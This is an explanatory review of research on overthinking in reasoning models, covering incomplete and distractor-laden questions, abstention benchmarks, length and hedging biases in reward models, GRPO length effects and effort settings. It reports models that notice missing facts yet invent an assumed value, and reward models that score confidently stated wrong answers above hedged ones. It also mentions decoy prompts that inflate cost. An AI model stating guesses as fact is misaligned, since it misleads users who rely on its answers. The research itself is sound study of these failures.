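The researchers suggest that a model can answer a perceptual question by rereading the prompt, while predicting a chain of events gives it more chances to invent a false intermediate state. They did not test this explanation, and the pattern did not hold in their other worlds. In chess, thinking slightly reduced both models' causal errors and cut Sonnet 4.6's overall error rate from 39.7 to 19.8 per cent. On questions about long records of computer commands, Sonnet 4.6 improved in every category as it reasoned more.

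GPT-5.5 also improved overall on the command records, from 86.4 per cent right without reasoning to 94.9 per cent at its best setting. But on questions whose right answer could be that the record did not contain enough information, it did worse at three of its four reasoning levels than without reasoning.

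## Short questions with missing or irrelevant information

A model may supply a missing fact or reasoning step, but it can't supply information that only the user has. "A steel rod is 1 metre long. What is its length in centimetres?" is a simple question. "A steel rod is 1 metre long. How much does it weigh?" is just as short but incomplete. It has no single answer because the weight also depends on the rod's thickness.

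The first question needs only the reply "100 centimetres". For the second, a model could use one sentence to ask how thick the rod is, say that the thickness is missing, or give a conditional answer such as "about 785 grams for each square centimetre of cross-section". A long reasoning trace is wasted because it cannot supply the thickness, and a reply that gives a single weight without stating an assumed thickness is made up.

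A missing detail is only one reason not to answer a question directly. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) also lists questions that have an unclear aim, rest on a false premise (as in Phare), depend on personal opinion, or have no known answer.

### Removing a fact from a question

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made mathematics questions unanswerable in three ways:

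- They generated 50 formulas with undefined letters, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?"
- They gave 300 elementary word problems the wrong question, so that a story about cookies might end by asking about pencils.
- They removed one necessary fact from each of 582 GSM8K problems and 58 competition problems.

They tested five models without reasoning traces and seven reasoning models, all from 2024 or early 2025. A reply counted as declining if it pointed out the missing information and either asked for it or refused to answer. The table shows results for seven of the models on GSM8K, where each incomplete problem has a complete original. The first three models have no reasoning trace.

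| Model | Tokens, complete | Tokens, incomplete | Declined, incomplete (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0 |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7 |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5 |

The reasoning models in the table wrote 2.4 to 4.4 times as much when a number was missing, while the other models wrote slightly less. Fan and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning training handle incomplete questions much better, which is clearly true of length but less so of declining to answer. OpenAI's o1 declined most often, and the models without reasoning traces still answered about half of the impossible problems. On the formulas, o1 declined 78 per cent of the time and o3-mini 76, compared with 70 for GPT-4o, 20 for Gemini 1.5 and 6 for R1.

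A broader comparison supports their conclusion. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions and found that training for reasoning made models decline to answer 24 per cent less often on average.

The formula results are hard to interpret because of the scoring. GPT-4o graded the end of each reply and was told to count a formula with variables as an answer. A sensible reply such as "It is ln(a + b), which can't be simplified" would therefore fail.

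When the gap was obvious, the main problem was unnecessary text. R1 declined to answer 84 per cent of the problems with mismatched stories and questions but wrote an average of 1,996 tokens, while GPT-4o declined 96 per cent and averaged 122 tokens.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

In one of the incomplete GSM8K problems, Kyle buys last year's best-selling book for $19.50, and the question is what it originally cost. In the complete problem, he gets a 25 per cent discount, so the original price was 19.50 ÷ 0.75, or $26. Without the discount rate, the problem has no single answer. A 10 per cent discount would make the original price $21.67, and a 50 per cent discount would make it $39.

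GPT-4o explained how the two prices were related and offered to finish the calculation if the user supplied the missing discount. R1 noted in its second paragraph that the problem gave no discount. It then considered sales tax and wrote that the price was impossible to determine, but suggested assuming a standard discount of perhaps 25 per cent. It next considered whether the question was part of a longer problem or a trick, and finally gave an answer based on an assumption.

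R1 suggested 25 per cent, the figure that Fan and colleagues had removed. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so the number may have come from R1's training data. Some answers that look invented in this experiment may therefore be answers to the complete problem.

R1's responses often mentioned early on that information might be missing. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for paragraphs that expressed doubt about missing conditions, and it found them in 95.5 per cent of R1's responses to incomplete GSM8K problems. The first doubt appeared in the second paragraph on average, while the responses averaged 54 paragraphs. But they found GPT-4o's judgements unstable, and they give no matching figure for complete problems. Without that figure, the high rate doesn't show that R1 could tell incomplete problems from complete ones, because it may have expressed the same doubts about both.

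*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates for two models from 2025, tested on incomplete questions in mathematics, science, history and medicine. DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model detected that information was missing in 45 per cent of its traces, and a thinking version of Qwen3-30B did so in 53 per cent. When the models did detect it, they declined to answer only about 40 per cent of the time.

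Gu and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to check first whether they had all the information they needed, to say so if anything was missing, and otherwise to answer in as few tokens as possible.

| Model | Prompt | Declined, incomplete (%) | Tokens, incomplete | Right, complete (%) | Tokens, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B | ordinary | 18.6 | 2,606 | 91.8 | 1,687 |
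| DeepSeek 14B | check first | 52.7 | 715 | 89.1 | 1,047 |
| Qwen3-30B | ordinary | 21.1 | 2,839 | 97.5 | 2,659 |
| Qwen3-30B | check first | 65.8 | 960 | 94.0 | 1,440 |

The prompt made both models decline far more incomplete questions, but it lowered their accuracy on complete ones by about three points. If guessing at an incomplete question is as harmful as an error on a complete one, the prompt is worthwhile for either model when more than about 7 per cent of questions are incomplete. The experiment did not test the check and the request for few tokens separately, so the small loss of accuracy may come from the request instead of the check.

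### Prompts that need almost no reasoning

*DNR Bench* (Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2025), short for "Don't Reason Bench", contains 150 prompts written to tempt models into unnecessary reasoning. It covers GPT-4o and seven reasoning models: R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini at high effort and four smaller DeepSeek models. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of acceptable replies, first without and then with added instructions to say so if a prompt was unanswerable, contained an error or contained no question.

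| Category | What the prompt contains | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary reference | a request about a document or code that isn't there | 72 / 96 | 96 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Indifferent | a difficult problem in passing, then an easy question | 84 / 8 | 80 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| Math | arithmetic that contradicts itself | 16 / 68 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 76 |
| Redundant | convoluted or repetitive wording | 100 / 100 | 40 / 100 | 0 / 76 |
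| Unanswerable | a question without a necessary detail | 42 / 98 | 12 / 82 | 0 / 20 |

These scores count only replies that finished within 1,000 tokens, so a longer reply failed even if its conclusion was correct. R1's zeros therefore do not mean that it always reached a wrong conclusion. With instructions and no token limit, R1 and o3-mini did better on average than GPT-4o.

One prompt describes a recipe with 200 millilitres of milk, of which 60 per cent goes into the batter and the rest is split equally between the frosting and glaze. The prompt also gives the frosting 70 millilitres, which contradicts the equal split of 40 millilitres each. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model identified the contradiction almost at once but still generated more than 29,000 tokens. With the added instructions, it gave an acceptable reply within 2,760 tokens.

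Hashemi and colleagues report that reasoning models wrote up to 70 times as many tokens as necessary, where "necessary" means the number GPT-4o wrote, which is not a minimum. When their colleagues answered a sample of the prompts, 60 per cent of the replies had ten words or fewer. With instructions, the models wrote 2 to 20 times as much as GPT-4o. The comparison may favour GPT-4o, because it generated many of the prompts and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, graded the replies.

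The results in the "indifferent" category show that a general warning can backfire. One prompt mentions a friend's problem about black holes, then asks how things are going. GPT-4o and Claude usually answered the easy question, but they often ignored it when given the warning.

Long reasoning on such prompts is also a security risk, because attackers can add decoy problems to a prompt to make a model more expensive to run.

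### Irrelevant numbers and code

Users and software can also give a model too much information. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant material to trivial counting questions. Here is an invented example in the same style: "You have an apple and an orange. There is a 40 per cent chance that the apple is sour. Calculate how many fruits you have." The correct answer to every question in the study was 2. They wrote 2,500 questions with irrelevant numbers and 2,500 with irrelevant Python code, each with one to five distractors.

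They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first, they changed the prompt and the reasoning budget. In the second, they sampled five responses to each question without controlling the length, then ranked them from shortest to longest.

Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, got nearly every question right without reasoning. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent on questions with irrelevant numbers. On questions with irrelevant code, it fell to about 80 per cent when the researchers raised the reasoning budget. R1 did worse when it set its own reasoning length. With five numerical distractors, it was right in 70 per cent of its shortest responses and 30 per cent of its longest.

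The evidence that longer reasoning causes errors is stronger for Opus 4 than for R1. Opus 4's accuracy fell with longer reasoning both when the researchers changed the reasoning budget and when they only ranked its responses by length. R1's accuracy fell steeply only in the ranking, so distraction may have caused its long traces rather than the other way around.

OpenAI's o3 was more stable with irrelevant numbers, perhaps partly because it wrote shorter traces. With code, more reasoning raised its accuracy when the researchers controlled the effort setting, although its overall accuracy was lower. But o3 did badly when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle. In one prompt, at least two of the people in a room probably shared a birthday, and the question was how many rooms there were. Adding distractors to such prompts improved o3's accuracy, presumably because they made the puzzle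 harder to recognise.

The Opus 4 results show that harmful overthinking can happen even on trivial text questions, although Gema and colleagues designed these distractors to mislead. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on GSM-IC, a set of GSM8K-style problems with irrelevant information added, so the type of distraction matters. The harmful distractors looked like something to calculate or run. Similarly, irrelevant answer options lengthened traces in OptimalThinkingBench.

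### Irrelevant text on newer models

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the counting tasks on 2026 models. The closest test is in *The Illusion of Robustness*, where Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of random made-up words before questions from SimpleQA-Verified and three other benchmarks. They ran most of the models without reasoning. The added words changed average accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4.

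Accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by more than these averages suggest. To measure these changes, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question with the added words and 20 without, then subtracted the change expected from chance. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, accuracy fell by 11 points for GPT-5.5 on SimpleQA-Verified and by 26 points for GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions.

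The affected questions differed from model to model, so users can't easily predict which ones will be affected. Changes tended to be somewhat larger when the model was already unsure before the words were added. Questions that a model always gets right should therefore be safer, but the researchers did not test trivial questions.

Text that resembles useful evidence can hurt performance much more. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of distraction to 11 benchmarks. The table shows the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, on two of them. MultihopRAG questions require facts from several documents, while AIME problems are self-contained.

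| Added material | MultihopRAG (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 84.0 | 87.7 |
| random document | 81.0 | 81.3 |
| unrelated chat | 82.8 | 83.3 |
| misleading text written for the question | 33.0 | 83.2 |

A likely reason for the difference is that misleading text competes with the real documents in MultihopRAG, whereas a mathematics problem contains everything the model needs.

Lee and colleagues report a drop of up to 80 per cent, but that figure comes from DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model and depends on using the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls by 45 per cent, from 48.5 to 26.8.

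The two studies also differ on whether more reasoning helps. Lee and colleagues found that longer reasoning traces came with lower accuracy when distractions were present, while Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that more reasoning partly reduced the instability. Both could be right, since a model can reason about misleading text but not about random words.

### What to add and when to ask

The question about Kyle's book can illustrate what these experiments imply for writing prompts. The additions below are invented.

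| Addition | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "He got 25 per cent off." | supplies the missing fact and shortens the reasoning | tested with complete and incomplete versions of the same problems |
| "The shop also sold 40 calendars at 15 per cent off." | invites an irrelevant calculation | tested on counting questions, inferred here |
| "Old best-sellers are often discounted." | makes a guess seem reasonable without settling the price | inferred |
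| a long chat about something else | sometimes changes the answer | tested on harder questions, inferred here |
| "If a fact is missing, say which one." | reduces guessing but may cost some accuracy on complete questions | tested together with a request for few tokens |

Long additions to a prompt can help if they are relevant. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study was the best predictor, but as Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Adding 16 examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

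Leaving out distracting text is probably safer than telling a model to ignore it, because Lee and colleagues found that prompting alone did not make models reliably resistant to distraction.

The experiments provide less evidence on when a model should ask a clarifying question. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored replies to 274 incomplete problems. A reply scored 0 if it silently invented the missing fact, 25 if it stated an assumption, 50 if it declined to answer, 75 if it gave a conditional answer, and 100 if it asked for the missing fact. GPT-5 averaged 20, R1 averaged 6, and Llama-3.3-70B, which has no reasoning trace, averaged 4. The lack of reasoning training was evidently no advantage on these subtler gaps.

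The researchers chose this ranking themselves and did not test it on users, who might often prefer a different order. Suppose someone asks what time it is in Paris when it is noon in London. Asking whether the user means Paris in France or Texas would score 100. Replying "1 p.m., assuming you mean Paris in France" would score 25, though most users would surely prefer that reply.

A clarifying question seems most useful when the missing fact would change the answer, the model can't safely guess it, and the user probably knows it. No experiment here tested that rule. Kyle's discount meets all three conditions, but the model can still explain the calculation before asking: "The original price was $19.50 divided by one minus the discount. At 25 per cent off, for example, it was $26. What was the discount?"

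## How training rewards make answers longer

Developers shape how much a model writes partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Chat models usually learn from a reward based on people's preferences between answers. Reasoning models also learn from a reward for getting the final answer right. Both rewards can make responses longer, but in different ways.

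### Rewards based on preferences

In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these choices to score new answers, and the chat model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores because of their length, the chat model learns to write long answers.

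*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers, using Llama-7B, an early Meta model, and three sets of preferences. The researchers grouped answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and compared the average reward before and after training within each band.

| Source of preferences | Tokens before training | Tokens after | Reward gain not due to length (%) | Pairs where the longer answer won (%) |
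|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human raters) | 100 | 230 | 2 | 55.7 |
| Stack (votes on technical answers) | 203 | 257 | 53 | 59.6 |
| RLCD (generated automatically) | 59 | 94 | 27 | 63.1 |

The 2 per cent figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. Keeping the trained model closer to its starting point raised the figure to 15 per cent, but most of the WebGPT gain still came from longer answers.

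The human raters only slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model amplified this preference. Its scores on WebGPT correlated with length at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most preference pairs, and that their confident predictions mostly followed length.

They also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Automatic judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the original model's 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary preference training. The judges' bias toward longer answers can't fully explain the similar results, since the length-only answers averaged 118 tokens and those from ordinary preference training averaged 230.

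### Corrections for length bias

Newer reward models can have the opposite bias, favoring shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on GSM8K problems. Each reward model compared a wrong answer with a right one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded to about 477 words. A model with no length bias would choose the right answer equally often in both cases.

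An older reward model chose the right answer no more often than chance when that answer was concise, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models chose the right answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and evidently overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues reduced both biases without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal values for padded answers and for concise ones, and used the difference between the averages as a direction that represents length. They then removed the component along that direction from the internal values before the model computed its score.

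The same study found a bias that favours hallucination more directly. All five reward models gave a higher score to a wrong answer stated plainly than to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Training a chat model on such scores rewards it for stating guesses as fact.

Penalising length can make this worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with a modern reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. The strongest penalty had these effects:

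| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (%) | 56 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 80 | 84 |

Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues argue that it discouraged hedging, which reward models already scored low. Accuracy on MMLU, where the model only has to choose an option, did not change. The experiment covers one small model, but saving 34 tokens per response does not justify losing 15 points of accuracy for anyone asking factual questions.

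They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found that none gave enough evidence that its correction removed one bias without creating another. Most researchers test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. But a chat model trained on the reward model's scores will write different answers, which may raise those scores in other ways.

Researchers were still trying to correct length bias in September 2026. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test made from real conversations in which people preferred the shorter of two answers. The longer answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that simply favours length would get every comparison wrong.

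### Rewards for correct answers

Developers often train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how long its reasoning is. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which many researchers have since adopted.

GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and gives each one an *advantage*:

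advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Right answers in a mixed group have a positive advantage, and wrong ones a negative advantage. Leaving out the limits on how far one update can change the model, training tries to increase the average over the group of

(1 ÷ number of tokens) × the sum over all tokens of (r × advantage),

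where r is the token's probability in the updated model divided by its probability before the update. A positive advantage makes the response's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that dividing a response's advantage by its number of tokens creates a bias that can make wrong responses longer over the course of training. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −1, one of 100 tokens receives a penalty of 0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens receives only 0.001.

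The correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by the same constant for every response and does not divide by the standard deviation. With a constant of 1,000, each token in both wrong responses would receive a penalty of 0.001, so the longer response's total penalty would be ten times the shorter one's.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Under both methods, responses became longer as the model improved. With GRPO, they kept growing after improvement had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this further growth and made wrong responses substantially shorter on five benchmarks, with similar accuracy. Some of the lengthening that developers had taken for better reasoning may therefore have come from GRPO's formula.

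### How much the division matters

Other researchers have found smaller effects. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to GSM8K questions grew from 281 to 295 tokens early in GRPO training, while correct answers stayed at 212. The test covered only 100 questions and 100 training steps, so the effect could grow with more training. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the length bias in GRPO as "not very significant" because the effects of correct and wrong responses roughly cancel out. It finds a more pronounced bias in GSPO, a related method.

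*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) disputes the explanation that dividing by length reduces the penalty for longer responses. A longer response has a larger divisor but also more tokens in the sum, so its total penalty need not be smaller. The paper instead attributes the effect to the token that ends a response. A negative advantage makes the model less likely to stop at that point, and a positive one makes it more likely. Both explanations predict that wrong answers push towards longer text, but by different mechanisms.

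Dr. GRPO removes the division, but this makes training updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). Another alternative is to average over all the tokens in the group, but this gives long responses more influence. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) concludes that neither this method nor GRPO's own averaging is fully satisfactory.

### Why easy questions get no pressure to be brief

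Dividing by length should *shorten* correct answers. With an advantage of +1, each token of a correct 100-token response gets a push of 0.01, compared with 0.001 for a 1,000-token response. One might expect this to keep a model's responses short on questions it nearly always gets right.

But the size of the advantage depends on how many responses in the group are right. Fatemi and colleagues derived a formula for this, which gives the following values for a group of eight:

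| Right responses | Advantage of a right response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none in the group |

When every response is right, every advantage is zero, and Fatemi and colleagues note that GRPO then no longer tends to shorten responses. In one of their experiments, progress stopped once the model consistently solved all eight training problems. If a model answered the steel rod question correctly eight times out of eight, a one-line response and a response with 13 solutions would both get an advantage of zero. GRPO's formula explains why wrong answers to hard problems may grow, but not why models write hundreds of tokens about 2 plus 3. That habit must come from something else, and it persists because nothing in the reward removes it.

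Training on harder problems is one likely source of longer answers. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model during GRPO training that rewarded only correctness and format. As accuracy improved, the model also wrote more words associated with checking after the right answer had appeared. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when a response is right, training also reinforces any needless checking after the answer.

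Zhai and colleagues attribute longer answers to the reward itself. In their mathematical model, a reasoner can advance towards the answer, idle or stop. Stopping too early loses the reward, while idling is not penalized, so the safe policy is to continue. They argue that this holds for any training algorithm and that something other than the correctness reward must encourage brevity.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* attributes the length effects to GRPO's averaging choices rather than to rewards for correct answers. This averaging can make wrong responses longer. Correcting it removes that effect, but the algorithm would still not favor a correct answer in 10 tokens over the same answer in 900.

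### Unsolved and solvable problems

Fatemi and colleagues also studied Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a second model to estimate how well a response is going. They trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so its reward was always negative. Its responses still grew longer. The model can't have learned that longer reasoning leads to better answers, because none of its responses were right.

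Their explanation is that, at PPO's usual settings, the average penalty per token is roughly proportional to the size of the negative reward divided by the length of the response, so a longer failed response produces a smaller loss. With GRPO, however, responses to four unsolvable problems shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. All the advantages were zero, and the responses probably shrank because a separate term that keeps the model close to its starting point favoured short text. Whether unsolved problems lengthen answers therefore depends on the algorithm.

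If failure lengthens responses, training on problems the model can sometimes solve should shorten them. The researchers trained two DeepSeek models further with PPO on just eight competition problems of this kind.

| Benchmark | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9 → 90.3 | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 10,510 → 6,632 |
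| AMC 2023 | 70.6 → 69.4 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4 → 88.1 | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 → 53.1 | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1 | 1,093 → 701 |

Average length fell by 54 per cent for the smaller model and 40 per cent for the larger one. The researchers report that average accuracy held steady or improved slightly, but only because scores rose on MMLU-STEM; both models lost one to three points on every mathematics benchmark. The MMLU-STEM gain may partly reflect better formatting, because the training penalised answers without the required box. The researchers also chose to report the versions of each model that gave short responses with reasonable accuracy, which favours their method. Still, responses became much shorter with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that much of the original text was unnecessary.

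### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Developers can also reward brevity directly, as long as a short wrong answer doesn't get a higher reward than a long right one. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter responses only when every sampled response to a problem is right, a case where GRPO otherwise applies no pressure. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) penalizes length heavily on simple problems and very lightly on complex ones, and always gives wrong answers zero reward.

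A small length penalty can have an unexpectedly strong effect in GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two correct responses earn 0.99 and 0.97 after the penalty. Their average is 0.98 and their standard deviation is 0.01, so their advantages are +1 and −1. A penalty ten times as large, giving 0.9 and 0.7, would produce the same advantages. A tiny difference in length can therefore affect the advantages as much as correctness does in a group where half the responses are correct.

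*APR* (2026) identifies this problem and avoids it by training only on groups that contain both right and wrong responses. This protects accuracy but also excludes the questions the model always gets right, where shortening responses is safest.

Another approach, S-GRPO, described by Yue and colleagues, inserts instructions to stop at several points in a single reasoning trace and gives a right answer a higher reward the earlier it comes. Unlike a general length penalty, it tests whether the model could already answer at each point.

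### Crediting separate parts of a trace

A trace that reaches the right answer and then abandons it contains both good and bad reasoning, but GRPO penalises all of it equally. In *Know When to Stop* (July 2026), Lee, Dai and colleagues proposed DASH, which divides the trace wherever the model commits to an answer, such as "the answer is 19", and scores each segment separately. DASH rewards segments that lead to a right answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong one. It gives less credit each time the model repeats the same right answer.

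If 19 had appeared in the trace about Mia's pencils before the switch to 4, GRPO would have discouraged the correct subtraction along with the later mistake. DASH would have rewarded the subtraction and penalised the switch.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia reasoning model on 16,500 mathematics problems. The brevity bonus in the table gave shorter correct answers a higher reward.

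| Training | Average accuracy, four benchmarks (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 55.65 | 46.1 |
| GRPO | 56.95 | 45.4 |
| GRPO with a brevity bonus | 56.88 | 45.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.13 | 50.3 |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 59.45 | 47.5 |

Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO raised the average by 1.3 points but lowered AIME 2025 accuracy by 2.8 points. The paper's results contradict its conclusion that DASH achieved the best AIME 2025 accuracy. Plain GRPO improved by only half a point with DASH, although a larger Microsoft model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, gained about four points.

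DASH made almost no difference to length compared with Dr. GRPO, but it reduced abandoned approaches by 41 per cent and hedging by 14 per cent. It is therefore better evidence that training can reduce harmful overthinking than that it can reduce verbose overthinking. DASH offers little for simple questions so far. It needs answers that a program can find and check, and the 4-billion-parameter model lost 1.7 points on the easier MATH500.

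### Visible answers and reasoning traces

Preference training is the better explanation for long visible answers. The judges score the text that users see, and the effect appeared in models that had no reasoning trace. The training algorithm may have contributed, because Liu and colleagues found that several popular PPO programs, including the one Singhal and colleagues used (TRL), also divide by response length. But in Singhal and colleagues' Stack experiment, answers averaged 203 tokens before preference training and 257 after it, compared with 148 when the preferences were balanced by length and nothing else changed, so the preferences were the main cause in that case. Hakim's suggestion that human raters taught large models to be wordy is therefore plausible, though this result doesn't show that the wordiness caused the models' errors.

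Rewards for correct answers better explain long reasoning traces, mostly because they don't penalize extra text. GRPO's division by length probably plays a smaller part, especially on simple questions. Some models also learned to write long traces by imitation. DeepSeek trained its smaller models on R1's outputs, which fits the finding that trace length on S1-Bench varied with model family rather than size. DeepSeek made R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and Liu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" in the base model's outputs before any reinforcement learning.

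Both causes can affect the same product, because a company may train a model to reason and then train its answers on preferences. A model in non-thinking mode may also carry its reasoning habits into the visible answer, as Qwen3-8B did on hard problems. Nearly all the training experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. They show what these rewards can do, but they don't establish how much each contributes to the length of a commercial model's replies in late 2026.

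## Effort settings, stopping rules and prompt wording

After a model is trained, developers can still shorten its output by choosing a lower effort setting, interrupting its reasoning, or rewording the prompt.

### The controls on offer in late 2026

Current Claude models decide for each request whether to write a reasoning trace and how long to make it, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a simple factual question may get no trace. Developers can influence this decision through five effort levels, from low to max. The default is high on most models and medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. No level guarantees a trace or a particular number of tokens.

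OpenAI has a similar setting that runs from "none" to "max", but the available levels depend on the model. GPT-5.6 accepts "none", according to OpenAI's *gpt 5.6*, while OpenAI's *model guidance* gives "low" as the lowest level for GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's version, the thinking level, controls the maximum depth of thinking, according to Basu Mallick and Schmid's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (2025). The *reasoning effort* reference page for LangChain, a programming library, lists Google's levels as "minimal", "low", "medium" and "high". Gemini 3 models use "high" by default, according to Google Cloud.

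The same effort setting can mean different things on different models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*, Sonnet 5 at medium effort is roughly as capable as Sonnet 4.6 at high effort.

Effort settings mainly change the reasoning trace. Other controls change the visible answer:

| Control | Reasoning trace | Visible answer |
|---|---|---|
| effort or thinking level | changes how often and how long the model thinks | may also change |
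| "Answer directly without deliberating." | discourages thinking on some models | not its purpose |
| "Provide concise, focused responses." | not its purpose | shortens it |
| verbosity setting | not its purpose | sets a low, medium or high level of detail |
| limit on total output tokens | can cut it off | can cut it off, or leave no room for it |

OpenAI introduced the verbosity setting with GPT-5 in 2025 and documented it in *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*. Newer models may not accept it.

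A short answer can follow a long reasoning trace that the developer doesn't see. Google returns only the final output by default, according to its *Gemini thinking*. Anthropic charges for the full trace even when the developer chooses not to see it. In one sample response in Anthropic's documentation, 312 of the 348 output tokens are thinking.

Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) describes the max effort level as "more prone to overthinking", while its Sonnet 5 guide warns of "under-thinking" on moderately complex tasks at low effort. To reduce thinking, Anthropic recommends lowering the effort level before trying different prompt wording. Its own tests support that order for Claude Fable 5.2, which kept thinking at medium effort and above when told to answer without deliberating.

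For visible answers, Anthropic recommends showing the model examples of suitably concise replies, which tend to work better than telling it what not to do. None of this documentation reports accuracy on simple questions at different settings, so the numerical evidence comes from older, mostly open models.

### Shorter-reasoning training and routers

Aggarwal and colleagues tested several remedies on both halves of OptimalThinkingBench, using downloaded versions of two models that other researchers had trained to reason more briefly. L1 and AdaptThink add length to the training reward, VeriThinker trains the model to check answers, and model merging combines the weights of a model that writes long traces with those of one that writes short traces. The table shows five of the six pairings of model and method they tested.

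| Model | Remedy | Accuracy, simple (%) | Thinking tokens, simple | Accuracy, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | none | 91.5 | 1,172 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | VeriThinker | 91.9 | 689 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | L1 | 91.1 | 1,037 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | AdaptThink | 90.8 | 211 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 98.1 | 1,588 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | model merging | 97.6 | 1,024 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | L1 | 97.5 | 867 | 34.6 |

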